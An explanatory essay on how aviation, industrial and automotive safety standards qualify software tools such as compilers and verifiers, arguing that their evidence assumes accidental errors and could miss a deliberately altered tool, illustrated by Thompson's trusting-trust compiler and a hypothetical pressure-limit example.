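# Why tool qualification in safety standards assumes accidental errors rather than malicious tools

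## Tool errors, compromised tools and what qualification means

Tool qualification is the process of producing evidence that engineers can rely on a software tool for a stated use in developing a safety-related product, such as a flight control computer, a car's brake controller or a chemical plant's shutdown system. Engineers write the software for these products as code or draw it as diagrams, and other programs then translate, analyse and test it. If one of those programs goes wrong, the product can be unsafe even though its designers made no mistake, so safety standards contain rules for tools as well as products.

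Three standards matter most here. DO-330, published jointly by the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, covers tools for aviation software and accompanies DO-178C, the standard for the airborne software itself. IEC 61508 covers industrial control and protection systems in general. ISO 26262 covers the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, and ISO (2018) describes it as the adaptation of IEC 61508 to those vehicles. All three standards concern functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly.

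The usual evidence for qualifying a tool is a record of past use, a set of tests or a controlled development process. These are good at finding mistakes, but a tool that somebody has altered on purpose can pass all of them.

### What the tools do and how they cause harm

A compiler translates source code, which programmers write in a language such as C, into object code, the machine instructions that the processor carries out. A code generator writes source code from a model, typically a block diagram. A verification tool examines the program but adds nothing to it. A static analyser, for instance, works out properties of the program's variables, such as the range of values each can take, without running the program. A model checker searches for ways the program could reach a state its designers have forbidden. A coverage tool records which parts of the code a set of tests has exercised.

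Leroy (2018), in *Trust in compilers, code generators, and software verification tools*, separates two risks. The first is miscompilation, in which a compiler produces bad code from a correct source program, so anything proved about the source no longer holds for the product. The second is unsoundness, in which a verification tool overlooks a state the program can reach and gives its users a false sense of safety. The safety standards make much the same distinction, between tools that can insert an error and tools that can fail to report one. Failing to report an existing error can still do harm, because a team that has replaced a manual review with the tool may have no other way of finding the error.

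Miscompilation is a practical problem. Leroy cites a defect in GCC, a widely used free compiler, that affected a short expression which halves a number, negates the result and halves it again. Every version from at least 3.1.0 to 4.7.2 compiled this expression incorrectly, whatever the target processor and optimisation settings. In another of Leroy's cases, GCC deleted a safety check from the Linux kernel. The code read through a pointer before testing whether it was null. C does not define what happens when a program reads through a null pointer, so GCC treated the later test as superfluous and removed it, which opened an exploitable security hole. Leroy classes this as a misunderstanding of the language, and nobody had intended the check to be removed.

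Qualification does find errors. *Tool qualification considerations for tools supporting STPA* (Krauss, Rejzek and Hilbes, 2015) cites a survey of people who had qualified tools under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. Of the participants, 44% had found errors in development tools while qualifying them, and 57% had found errors in verification tools. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that qualification is more than paperwork.

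### Random failures and systematic faults

Functional safety distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic faults. Random hardware failures have physical causes such as wear or corrosion. Nobody can predict when a given component will fail, but the failure rate across many components is fairly steady, so engineers can use it in calculations. Systematic faults come from mistakes in specification, design or production, and they recur whenever the same conditions recur. Software does not wear out, so its faults are systematic. Every copy of a program contains the same faults, so a backup computer running the same program will go wrong on the same input.

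The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, as quoted in Ladkin (2018), *Systematic and random error in systems*, defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar can eliminate. A note to the definition classes any failure of a safety-related system that is not a random hardware failure as systematic. Ladkin glosses "random" in this standard as "your kit breaks", which differs from the word's meaning in statistics.

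Safety standards treat tool faults as systematic, meaning built-in defects that show up every time the conditions are right, as a compiler bug does. They are often mistakenly said to treat these faults as random. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, classifies software faults in general as systematic. EL-Sayed's 2024 presentation *IEC 61508*, from the certification company UL Solutions, lists supporting tools among the sources of systematic faults.

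The standards assume that faults are unintended, although their definitions do not mention intention. A defect planted deliberately in a compiler also has a deterministic effect, and only a modification will remove it, so on a literal reading it causes systematic failures like any other defect. The assumption comes from the causes that people have in mind and the remedies they choose. The examples of causes that IEC 61508 attaches to its definition are human errors in the safety requirements, in the design, manufacture, installation or operation of the hardware, and in the design and implementation of the software.

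The working methods follow the same idea. Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, in *ISO 26262*, describe how to evaluate a chain of tools for a car project. For each use of each tool, the analysts list "potential tool errors", things that could go wrong with that type of tool according to Murphy's law, such as a loss of data in an output file. They then look for a check elsewhere in the process that would detect each error, or a restriction on the tool's use that would prevent it. Murphy's law is a reasonable guide to accidents, but it gives analysts no reason to consider a compiler designed to fail in one chosen place and work correctly wherever someone is likely to look.

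Most evidence about tools comes from samples. A team sees a tool handle some programs correctly and infers that it will handle others correctly too. This inference is reasonable as long as the location of the remaining faults is unrelated to the choice of sample. That is roughly true when the faults are accidental, but it may be quite false if someone has sabotaged the tool.

### When a tool needs qualification

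Not every tool needs qualification. With one reservation about IEC 61508, the standards require it when people rely on a tool's output without checking it. Lawford's *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards* compares the clauses. DO-330 calls for qualification when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required process "without its output verified". The first edition of ISO 26262 applies its tool clause where required activities rely on a tool functioning correctly and nobody examines or verifies the relevant outputs.

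If engineers compare every line from a code generator with the diagram it came from, a faulty generator does no more damage than a careless programmer whose work gets a full review. Bagnara (2021) applies the same reasoning to other tools in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*. Manually verifying the assembly code from a compiler can reduce or remove the demands on the compiler, whereas using a coding-rule checker to justify leaving out tests raises the demands on the checker.

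*Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, reports that typical aerospace projects do not qualify their compiler, because tests of the finished application verify the compiler's output. Aviation therefore usually relies on product testing to guard against a bad compiler, which makes it important to define what counts as checking. Lawford describes a puzzling case in which an engineer uses two different tools to answer the same question about a model and compares the answers. Read literally, DO-330 and ISO 26262 seem to require qualification of neither tool, since each checks the other.

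The reservation about IEC 61508 concerns tools that can put errors into the executable code. Slotosch and colleagues find nothing in its second edition that allows later checks to replace qualification of such a tool, and Lawford also suspects that checking a tool's output does not exempt it. A draft third edition, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), defines direct and indirect verification of a tool's output according to whether the verification depends on other software tools, which brings its vocabulary closer to that of the other two standards.

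Qualification also applies to a particular use of a tool, not to the tool itself. The aviation definition refers to obtaining credit for a tool "within the context of a specific airborne system". Bagnara explains that under ISO 26262, validation must take place in the user's own environment, with the exact configuration used in production. The vendor can supply material to help, but the user remains responsible. Bagnara, who is also chief technology officer of a tool vendor, calls talk of "certified tools" a marketing hoax.

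The Forum for Aeronautical Software describes the aim of tool qualification as assurance that "the tool is not introducing any errors in the product or masking errors". A tool deliberately built or altered to do either defeats that aim, but the qualification evidence might not reveal it.

### Compromised tools

A compromised tool is a development or verification tool that someone has deliberately altered so that it harms the products made or checked with it. An insider at the vendor might alter the tool, an intruder might replace the vendor's download, or malware might tamper with the tool on the engineer's own computer, as Stuxnet did with the engineering software for industrial controllers. An altered compiler can insert a fault, and an altered static analyser can fail to report a particular defect that the attacker has placed in the source. The condition under which a compromised tool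 misbehaves is called its trigger, and could be a date, a customer's name or a particular function in the source code.

The classic demonstration comes from *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), in which Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a C compiler with two additions. The first recognised the source code of the Unix login command and compiled it so that it accepted a password known to Thompson as well as the user's real one. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so the second recognised the source of the C compiler, which is itself written in C, and reinserted both additions whenever someone compiled it. Thompson described compiling the altered source once, installing the result as the official compiler and then deleting the additions from the source. Clean compiler source would then produce a compromised compiler, and the login command would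 keep accepting Thompson's password with "no trace in source anywhere". Reading the source does not reveal the attack, because the attack remains only in the executable compiler. Thompson added that an assembler, a loader or even processor microcode would have served as well, and that such an attack is harder to detect at lower levels.

A simpler hypothetical case, close to a safety engineer's concerns, is a compiler that mistranslates only one control function, named `limit_pressure`. In the source code, this function opens a relief valve when the pressure in a vessel exceeds 80 bar. The compiler recognises the function and writes 95 into the object code instead of 80. It correctly translates the rest of the plant's software and every other customer's programs. The source is correct, so reviewing it will not reveal the fault. The fault is also systematic, since the compiler produces the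 same wrong limit every time anyone compiles the function. One can test any method for gaining confidence in tools by asking whether it would catch this compiler.

### How an attacker differs from a bug

Three properties set the attacker behind such a compiler apart from a bug: choice of target, knowledge of the tests, and concealment.

Accidental bugs are most common where compilers are complicated. Leroy attributes them to intricate algorithms, the endless variety of programs a compiler must accept, and misreadings of the language definition. None of these causes depends on what a function is for, so a bug in the translation of comparisons would be as likely to break a display routine as a pressure limit. It would also break other people's programs, and some of them would complain. An attacker picks the pressure limit because of the damage that follows, and can give the fault a trigger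 so narrow that nobody else encounters it. Thousands of satisfied customers are then no evidence that the fault is absent.

The tests are rarely secret. Anyone can buy the standards, and vendors sell qualification kits that contain a validation suite, a fixed set of test programs with known correct results. Bagnara estimates that a compiler's suite contains tens of thousands of tests, and wants users to receive the source code of the software that runs them so they can inspect it. This openness helps honest users, but it also lets an attacker run the altered compiler through the suite in advance and adjust the trigger until every test passes. Someone who knows the project's own test plan can tailor the alteration to that too. If the engineers test `limit_pressure` at 79, 81 and 120 bar, a slightly more elaborate alteration can give the right response at those three values and the wrong one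 at 90.

An accidental bug stays in the compiler's source, where a reviewer may find it, and produces the same symptoms for everyone who meets the conditions. An attacker can thoroughly remove the evidence from the source, as Thompson's compiler shows. Even someone who notices the symptom may not recognize the attack, because deliberate miscompilation can look identical to a bug from the outside. Thompson remarked that miscompilation of this sort would be called a compiler bug if it were not deliberate. An engineer who found the 95 in the object code might well just file a bug report.

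## Aviation: DO-178C and DO-330

DO-178C sorts airborne software into five levels according to the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. Level A is for software that could cause or contribute to a catastrophic failure. Level D is for software whose failure would have only minor effects, and Level E has no objectives. A separate safety assessment of the aircraft's systems sets the level. The level determines how much evidence the software needs. It also determines, along with how engineers use a tool, how much evidence the tool needs.

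### Three criteria and five tool levels

*Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook* (Kornecki, 2007) quotes DO-178B's aim for tool qualification, which is that a tool that replaces a required process, and whose output nobody verifies, must give confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process. DO-178C keeps this aim. The tool is therefore measured against a competent, honest engineer who sometimes makes mistakes.

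DO-178C then classifies tools by three criteria. Criterion 1 covers tools that can insert an error because their output becomes part of the airborne software. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) calls the automatic code generator the main and perhaps only example in practice. Criterion 3 covers tools that can fail to detect an error but not insert one, such as a checker that compares source code with a coding standard.

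Criterion 2 covers verification tools whose results a team also uses to justify dropping some other work. For example, a team might use a static analyser to look for divisions by zero and then use its results to justify skipping some tests. The same analyser could fall under criterion 2 in one project and criterion 3 in another, because the criterion depends on what the team claims for it. Pothon explains that DO-178C relies on several layers of verification to catch errors, and that a criterion 2 claim removes one of them.

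The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which ranges from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), the European regulator, EASA, accepts DO-330 as a method of qualifying tools and assigns the levels as follows.

| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
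|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: output becomes part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: could miss an error, and its results justify dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

### What evidence each level needs

At TQL-5 nearly all the evidence comes from the tool's user. The user writes the tool operational requirements, which describe what the tool has to do in the project, and checks that they are correct. The user then installs the tool, tests it against the requirements, and confirms that it meets the project's needs. The user also does some administrative work, such as archiving the exact version and reviewing the tool's known problems. Pothon points out that a user can do all this without any data from the tool's developer. The operational requirements need only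 describe the functions that the user relies on, so the tool's other functions may go unexamined.

At TQL-4 the evidence begins to cover the inside of the tool. The developer has to write requirements for every function, including those the user never asked for, and test the tool against them. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set out what the stricter levels add:

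- TQL-3 adds detailed low-level requirements, checks of the tool's source code against them, and tests that execute every statement of that source.
- TQL-2 adds tests that take every decision in the source both ways. It also requires independence for 16 objectives, which means that someone other than the author does the checking.
- TQL-1 adds a more demanding measure of test coverage, called modified condition/decision coverage, and extends independence to 11 more objectives.

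These stricter levels could expose a crude attack. Suppose an insider adds a few lines to the source code of a code generator so that it writes 95 instead of 80 whenever it processes `limit_pressure`. Nobody has to look at that source at TQL-5, but reviewers examine it at TQL-3 and above. Tests based on the tool's requirements would probably never run the added lines, so the coverage measurement would also show a gap that somebody has to explain.

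The protection is much weaker if the vendor is compromised. In Pothon's breakdown for commercial tools, the developer does all the development and internal verification, so the user depends on the developer's account of both. The protection is also weaker if the attack exists only in the tool's executable. DO-178C has an objective for Level A software that concerns object code with no counterpart in the source. Holloway and Graydon find that TQL-1 replaces this objective with an analysis of how well the tests exercised external components, such as operating-system routines that the tool calls. Even at TQL-1, source review would miss the backdoor in Thompson's compiler, and the developer's tests would miss it too if the attacker had designed the trigger to avoid them.

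DO-330 also covers the tools developers use to build other tools. Pothon explains that if such a tool could inject an error into the tool under qualification and itself needs qualification, it has to meet the same TQL. This requirement covers the route Thompson's attack took, but it relies on the same kinds of evidence as for the tool under qualification.

A tool's service history, the record of its past operation, can also count as evidence. Pothon considers credit for service history very difficult to obtain for airborne software but more realistic for tools. In one acceptable route Pothon describes, a team first qualifies a verification tool at TQL-5 and keeps its other checks in place. If the records later show that one of those checks never finds errors, the team can propose dropping it. This proposal is a criterion 2 claim, which requires TQL-4 for Level A or B software, and the service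 history supplies the additional evidence.

This makes sense when errors are accidental, since a check that has found nothing for years is probably redundant. But a compromised tool with a narrow trigger builds up the same clean record. By the time the attacker's defect appears, the team may have dropped the check that would have found it.

### The argument for a TQL-5 tool

DO-178C and DO-330 list objectives but seldom explain why meeting them is enough. Holloway and Graydon wrote out the implicit reasoning of both documents as an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence and premises support a conclusion. They stayed close to the text, avoided guessing at the committee's reasons, and evaluated the DO-178C argument only after completing it. For a TQL-5 tool, the main argument starts from six premises:

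1. The team has identified the tool, described its intended use and determined the TQL it needs.
2. The team has defined the tool operational requirements in sufficient detail.
3. Those requirements are correct.
4. The team has installed the tool correctly in its development environment.
5. The functions and outputs of the installed tool comply with the requirements.
6. The tool meets the needs of the software process in which the team uses it.

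If all six hold, the tool's operational processes are adequate. The tool is therefore correct with respect to its operational requirements, and so performs its intended function with the confidence that TQL-5 demands. If the team chose the right TQL, the tool then gives at least as much confidence as the process it replaces. A supporting argument about the quality of the evidence rests on the premises that configuration management (the control of versions and records), quality assurance and liaison with the certification authority are all adequate.

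Suppose the tool is a static analyser that someone has altered to overlook one planted defect in `limit_pressure`. Premises 1 to 3 concern the team's own documents and are true. Premise 4 is also true, because the team has correctly installed the altered file. Premises 5 and 6 are false, but the team will believe them because its evidence comes from test cases that do not include the planted defect. The review of known problems finds none, because nobody has reported any.

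Configuration management offers one real defence, a control to ensure that the team uses only authorised releases of the tool. Comparing the tool with the archived copy could reveal that an intruder replaced the file after the team approved it, but would not help if the vendor delivered the altered version, because the archived copy would be altered too.

### Testing the product instead of the compiler

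A compiler's output becomes part of the airborne software, so under criterion 1 a compiler for Level A software would need TQL-1 if nobody verified its output. In practice teams verify it, so compilers usually go unqualified. Kornecki quotes the rule in DO-178B that once a team has successfully verified the software product, the compiler "is considered acceptable for that product". A supporting document, DO-248B, adds that this acceptance does not necessarily extend to other products and does not qualify the compiler.

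Cost also discourages tool qualification. Kornecki observes that the standard already requires verification after each software transformation, so a team has little reason to spend far more on qualifying the tool that performs it. Vendors may also have to disclose how their tools work, which they are reluctant to do. Kornecki's team searched for qualified development tools and found only a handful.

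This policy helps against sabotage, whatever its original purpose, because the tests run on the machine code that the compiler produced and so do not depend on trust in the compiler. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, a Level D project already has to show that the executable code complies with the high-level requirements, handles abnormal conditions and works on the target computer. From Level C upwards, the team also has to test the code against the low-level requirements.

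Suppose `limit_pressure` belongs to Level A software in an aircraft's hydraulic system and pressures are whole numbers of bar. The requirement is to open the relief valve above 80 bar. If the compiler has written 95 instead of 80, a boundary test at 81 bar detects this simplest version of the attack because the valve stays shut. Testers who try only 70 and 120 bar would miss it, since the valve responds correctly at both.

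The tests also have to run on the delivered build. Engineers often measure coverage by adding counters to the source code and compiling that version separately. An altered compiler could compile the version with counters correctly and sabotage only the delivered build.

An attacker who knows that the test values are 79, 81 and 120 bar can make the compiler turn the single comparison in the source into two comparisons in the object code, so that the valve opens if the pressure is above 95 bar or exactly 81 bar. All three tests then pass, but the valve stays shut at 90 bar.

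### Structural coverage

Structural coverage analysis identifies any parts of the program that the requirements-based tests didn't reach. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, stresses that this analysis is a way of judging the tests, not a further kind of testing. If the coverage is sufficient, the team needs no additional tests.

The required coverage rises with the software level, starting from none at Level D. At Level C the tests have to execute every statement, and at Level B every decision has to come out both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, which also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can affect the outcome by itself. For example, if a valve opens when the pressure is high and a manual lock is off, the tests have to show that changing just the pressure or just the lock changes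 the result.

DO-248C, which supports DO-178C, says coverage analysis helps demonstrate the "absence of unintended functions", which sounds like a defence against sabotage. The reasoning is that code without a corresponding requirement may not run during requirements-based tests, so it shows up as a gap. This works well against some attacks. If a programmer hid a line in the source that disabled the relief valve after a certain date, ordinary tests would not reach that line, and the analysis would report it.

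Measuring coverage on the source does not reveal the altered compiler's sabotage, because the sabotage is not in the source. The source of `limit_pressure` contains one comparison, and tests at 79 and 81 bar exercise both outcomes, so coverage is complete.

DO-178C also allows teams to measure coverage on the object code, but this doesn't expose the version with two comparisons. The test at 120 bar satisfies "above 95", the test at 81 bar fails that comparison but satisfies "exactly 81", and the test at 79 bar fails both. Together, the three tests execute every instruction and take every branch both ways, yet the valve still stays shut at 90 bar. Object-code coverage would reveal an added branch that the tests never take, such as a check for a future date, but not code that the attacker has designed so that the tests exercise all of it.

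### Object code that cannot be traced to source

Level A software needs one further analysis because compilers sometimes add machine code that does not correspond to anything visible in the source. A typical example is an array-bound check, which tests whether a program is about to read beyond the end of a list. A team that measures coverage only on the source cannot tell whether its tests exercised the added code.

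Morton's *Object Code Verification and DO-178C Objective A7-9*, a paper from the tool vendor LDRA, traces the history of this rule. It appeared in the body of DO-178B in 1992 but not in the tables of objectives, and parts of the industry resisted it. DO-178C added it to the tables. The rule applies to code that introduces "branches or side effects that are not immediately apparent" in the source. The team has to identify such code and verify that it is correct, by review, analysis or test.

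DO-248C describes two ways to look for this code. A team can compile sample programs containing the language constructs that the project uses and examine the samples' object code, or it can examine the object code of the delivered program. Morton reports that sampling is more common.

The certification authorities gave more detailed advice in a 2002 position paper, CAST-12. The Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST) was a group of civil aviation officials from Asia, Europe and the Americas, according to LDRA's *object code verification*. CAST-12 is now defunct and, according to Rapita Systems, another tool vendor, no longer publicly available. Morton quotes its procedure for reviewing a complete program. Engineers compare the source with assembly listings, a readable form of the machine instructions, and look for anything the compiler added beyond what the source statements need.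 The authority then examines the results and some representative pairs of source and object code. LDRA's *The significance of Object Code Verification* explains that CAST-12 also outlined how to save time with a sample application built from typical constructs.

AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016) shows how thorough the sampling approach can be. AdaCore sells a compiler for the language Ada, and the 545-page study examines one version of that compiler for one family of processors. The analysts worked through the Ada reference manual, wrote a sample for each permitted feature, added samples that combine features, and inspected the resulting assembly code. One sample shifts the bits of a number by a variable amount. The source contains no visible decision, but the assembly code compares the amount with 7 and may jump to another instruction. In each of 48 sections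 on cases like this, the analysts defined what the added code should do, tested it, and checked which instructions the tests executed.

The results hold only for the compiler version and settings that AdaCore examined. Morton adds that the sampling approach assumes the compiler will always translate a given construct in the same way, regardless of the surrounding code. Relying on this assumption is a modest risk with a compiler that hasn't been tampered with, but a compromised compiler is built to violate it. The samples contain comparisons but no function called `limit_pressure`, so the compiler translates them all correctly and the study finds no errors. Rapita Systems notes that a team may be able to get some of its evidence from the tool provider, which is efficient but doesn't help if the provider is compromised.

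Analysis of the delivered program is much more likely to catch the attack. In the version with two comparisons, the object code of `limit_pressure` contains a branch with no counterpart in the source, which is what the analysts look for. The simpler version, which replaces 80 with 95, could escape them because AdaCore counts object code as directly traceable if its structure is equivalent to that of the source, and changing a number does not change the structure. But a test at 81 bar catches that version. Boundary tests and analysis of the delivered code therefore complement each other, since an attacker who adds logic to get past the tests gives the analysts something to find. An attacker might still evade both by putting the extra logic into arithmetic that needs no branches.

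Morton notes that CAST-12 accepted assembly listings in place of object code, which is much harder to read. The compiler usually produces these listings, and a compromised compiler could print a harmless listing while writing something else into the object code. Engineers can avoid this problem by using an independent tool to convert the delivered file back into assembly code.

Analysing a whole program can be fast enough to be practical. Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska (2015) developed a source-to-object traceability tool for an Airbus control system, which they describe in *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*. Certification authorities accepted the associated workflow for Level A. The tool's vendor, Verified, advertises that it can process hundreds of thousands of lines in seconds to minutes. The tool looks for object code that cannot be traced to the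 source, which is a narrower task than proving that the binary and the source mean the same thing, as engineers have attempted for nuclear protection software. DO-178C requires this traceability analysis only at Level A, so a team working at Level B could omit it.

### Correctness, safety and the integrity of records

Holloway and Graydon also assessed the DO-178C argument as a whole. One of their observations relevant to sabotage is that the argument draws a conclusion about safety from premises that are entirely about correctness. They write that "in general, equating safety and correctness is not justified", but they accept the step here on the assumption that a separate safety process has produced requirements that include everything necessary for safety. Software that meets all of those requirements would then be safe enough.

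An attack can defeat this reasoning in two ways. First, the requirements may not cover deliberate interference because nobody considered it during the safety process. Aviation addresses that subject in separate security documents, DO-326A and DO-356A. Second, the requirements may be complete but the evidence of compliance misleading, as when `limit_pressure` passes its tests but fails at 90 bar.

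The link to safety is even less direct for tools. Developers of airborne software must tell the safety assessors about any requirements they add. Under DO-330, tool developers must justify the requirements they add and check that these do not harm the functions and outputs the user expects.

Holloway and Graydon also observe that every branch of the argument ends in data items, which are the plans, requirements, test results and other records that serve as evidence. They conclude that the argument relies critically on the integrity of these records, meaning that they are unambiguous, complete, verifiable, consistent, modifiable and traceable. They had to assume these qualities because DO-178C is not consistently clear about how to demonstrate them. For example, it has specific objectives for showing that requirements are consistent, but none for showing directly that they are complete. They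 suggest that differences in how much proof assessors demand may explain some of the variation in the effort needed to gain approval.

The six qualities don't include resistance to forgery, and a false test result can have all of them. Aviation relies on product testing to catch a bad compiler, but other tools often run those tests and record the results. A compromised test tool could record that the valve opened at 81 bar when it had stayed shut. If the team claims no further credit for the tool, it needs only TQL-5, even for Level A software.

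## Road vehicles: ISO 26262

In aviation, a tool needs no qualification if the team verifies its output, and the thoroughness of that verification does not change the tool's level. ISO 26262 is more graduated. A team developing a car's electronics estimates how likely someone would be to notice if the tool went wrong, and has to produce evidence about the tool itself only when that likelihood is too low.

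The rules are in clause 11 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018), under the heading "Confidence in the use of software tools". They work together with the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which rates hazards from A (lowest) to D (highest). Engineers assign the level based on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. Requirements on the same system can have different levels. For example, *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2020) describes a BMW automated driving system that must not switch itself off by mistake (ASIL D) and must not switch on before its components are ready (ASIL B).

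### Tool impact, error detection and confidence level

Tool qualification starts with a plan. According to *The Qualification of Software Tools in Compliance with ISO 26262* (Bagnara, 2020), the plan covers the tool's identity and configuration, its intended use, its computing environment, the highest ASIL involved and the planned qualification methods. The team also needs a list of the tool's known malfunctions and a way to avoid each one.

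The team then evaluates each use of the tool. In *LLVM in the Automotive Industry* (2025), Urribarri, a safety engineer at Toyota's software company Woven, describes this step as a lightweight hazard analysis. Urribarri says its goal is to understand how "defects in the tool could lead to defects in the product", not to prove that the tool is safe. The evaluation produces two ratings, and Lawford quotes the standard's wording for both.

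Tool impact (TI) concerns whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car or leave one undetected. The team may choose TI1 if it has an argument that neither can happen. Otherwise it must choose TI2.

Tool error detection (TD) concerns the measures that would prevent the malfunction or reveal it. These can be inside the tool or anywhere else in the development process. TD1 means a high degree of confidence that they would work, TD2 a medium degree, and TD3 covers everything else. TÜV SÜD's *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, a presentation from a German certification company, describes TD3 as "detection by coincidence". The two ratings together give the tool confidence level (TCL):

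| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Urribarri explains that the tool confidence level (TCL) measures how much trust the team needs to place in a tool, and so how much evidence the team needs. The name is slightly misleading, because a high TCL does not mean that the tool has earned much confidence. A TCL1 tool needs no qualification, even in an ASIL D project.

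Tool vendors often quote typical levels. *Software on wheels* (Quadros, 2023), written for the processor designer Arm, puts a text editor at TCL1, a debugger at TCL2 and a compiler with its associated tools at TCL3. Texas Instruments, which makes processors and compilers for them, also puts compilers at TCL3. Both companies offer material for qualifying their compilers. TCL3 is a sensible default for a customer who does little checking, but the level depends on how the team uses the tool, so the same compiler can be TCL1 in a project with thorough tests.

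### A compiler rated TCL1

ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, shows how checking a tool's output affects the tool's classification. Its example is a code generator that might translate a model incorrectly. If nobody checks the generated code, the rating is TD3 and the generator is TCL3. If the team fully verifies the code with tests, reviews and static analysis, the rating is TD1 and the generator drops to TCL1.

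A compiler can also be rated TCL1. Suppose that `limit_pressure`, with its relief valve and 80-bar limit, is now part of a car's brake controller. The compiler could produce object code that behaves differently from the source. This could clearly affect safety, so the team chooses TI2. The team's tests run the compiled code on the type of processor used in the car and compare the results with expected values. Slotosch and colleagues think such a comparison would very likely detect bad object code. If the team agrees, it records TD1 and therefore TCL1, and needs no further evidence about the compiler.

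This rating can be too generous even for ordinary bugs. Urribarri warns that testing the output alone can miss some kinds of compiler bug. One reason, according to Bagnara, is that tests that achieve full modified condition/decision coverage of the source may achieve only 50% to 80% at the level of machine instructions. In Bagnara's example, a short C function runs a loop a given number of times and adds up the results. A single test that runs the loop once covers all of the source. With strong optimisation, however, the compiler produces separate code to handle four steps of the loop at a time. The test never reaches that code, so it would miss a bug there.

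Still, more tests would make TD1 reasonable for bugs, but the compiler that writes 95 instead of 80 is a different case. Suppose the pressure sensor reports whole numbers from 1 to 200 bar. The valve then stays shut at the 15 readings from 81 to 95, when it should open. If the team tests 50 readings chosen at random, the probability of hitting at least one of those 15 is 1 − (185/200)^50, or about 98%, which most engineers would call a high degree of confidence.

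An attacker who has seen the 50 readings can tailor the alteration to avoid them, so the test has no chance of detecting it. The team could draw new random readings after compiling the code, so that nobody could know them in advance. This helps, but the attacker can respond by making the fault narrower. If the valve fails only at 90 bar, 50 new readings have about a 22% chance of finding the fault, although such a narrow fault may also do less harm.

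A team gives a TD rating to a type of error, such as "wrong object code", based on how likely its checks are to detect a typical error of that type. This is reasonable when the errors are accidental. But an attacker chooses the error that the checks are least likely to detect, so the team would need to know the lowest probability of detection, which may be far below the typical one.

The definition of TD1 is not restricted to accidental malfunctions, so a cautious team could decide that it has no real confidence of detecting sabotage and choose TD3. The compiler would then be TCL3 and need qualification. Qualification would help only if its methods were better than the tests at finding sabotage.

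### The four qualification methods

Clause 11 offers four methods, and the team chooses one or more of them. TÜV SÜD reproduces the recommendations from the first edition of the standard, published in 2011:

| Method | TCL3, ASIL A–B | TCL3, ASIL C–D | TCL2, ASIL A–C | TCL2, ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | highly recommended | recommended | highly recommended | recommended |
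| Evaluation of the tool development process | highly recommended | recommended | highly recommended | recommended |
| Validation of the tool | recommended | highly recommended | recommended | highly recommended |
| Development in accordance with a safety standard | recommended | highly recommended | recommended | highly recommended |

The preferred evidence for lower hazards is a good track record or a well-run vendor, while for higher hazards it is tests and stricter development. The recommendations for TCL2 and TCL3 differ only at ASIL C.

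**Confidence from use** requires earlier use of the tool for the same purpose and under comparable working conditions. There must be enough data, the tool's specification must not have changed, and known errors must have been collected systematically. TÜV SÜD notes that these conditions are hard to meet because tools change often and people use them in different ways. Arm's approach makes them easier to meet. Quadros explains that Arm's qualified compilers come from versions that the company freezes every few years and then supports for a long time.

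The altered compiler can meet every condition because its specification is unchanged and its fault is triggered only in narrow circumstances, which keeps it out of the error reports. If an intruder replaces a well-established compiler with an altered copy, the copy also inherits the original's record, including any statistics derived from it.

**Evaluation of the development process** means assessing how the vendor developed the tool against a suitable national or international standard. TÜV SÜD says this requires an audit of the vendor, and another audit for new versions. An auditor might notice that one employee can change the compiler without a review, and catching this would make sabotage by an insider harder. But the audit covers how the vendor works, so it can't detect that somebody replaced a file after the vendor released it.

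Validation must show that the tool meets its specified requirements. The team must analyse any errors that occur and examine how the tool reacts to anomalous operating conditions. For a compiler, this usually means running a validation suite. The suite's tests are fixed, so an attacker can study them beforehand.

Texas Instruments adds an unusual check for customers working at ASIL C or D. The customer builds the application with a special version of the compiler that records which parts of the compiler's own code run. Texas Instruments compares this record with the parts that its release tests exercised, to find out whether the customer depends on something the tests missed. The comparison could also expose sabotage, since instructions that run only when the compiler meets `limit_pressure` would appear in the customer's record but not in the vendor's. An attacker who alters only the normal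 version of the compiler would escape detection, and an insider who can edit the comparison might too.

Schmid and colleagues used validation to qualify a verification tool, the open-source model checker NuSMV. The BMW system has two redundant channels, each able to drive the car, and logic that decides which one is in charge. The researchers modelled this logic as seven connected state machines with more than 6,000 potential combinations of states, and used NuSMV to search for combinations that broke the safety requirements. The dangerous malfunction was a false negative, in which the checker misses a violation. They therefore inserted failures into the model and into the links between the state machines to see whether the checker would find them. They treated the checker as a black box and considered a subset of cases sufficient.

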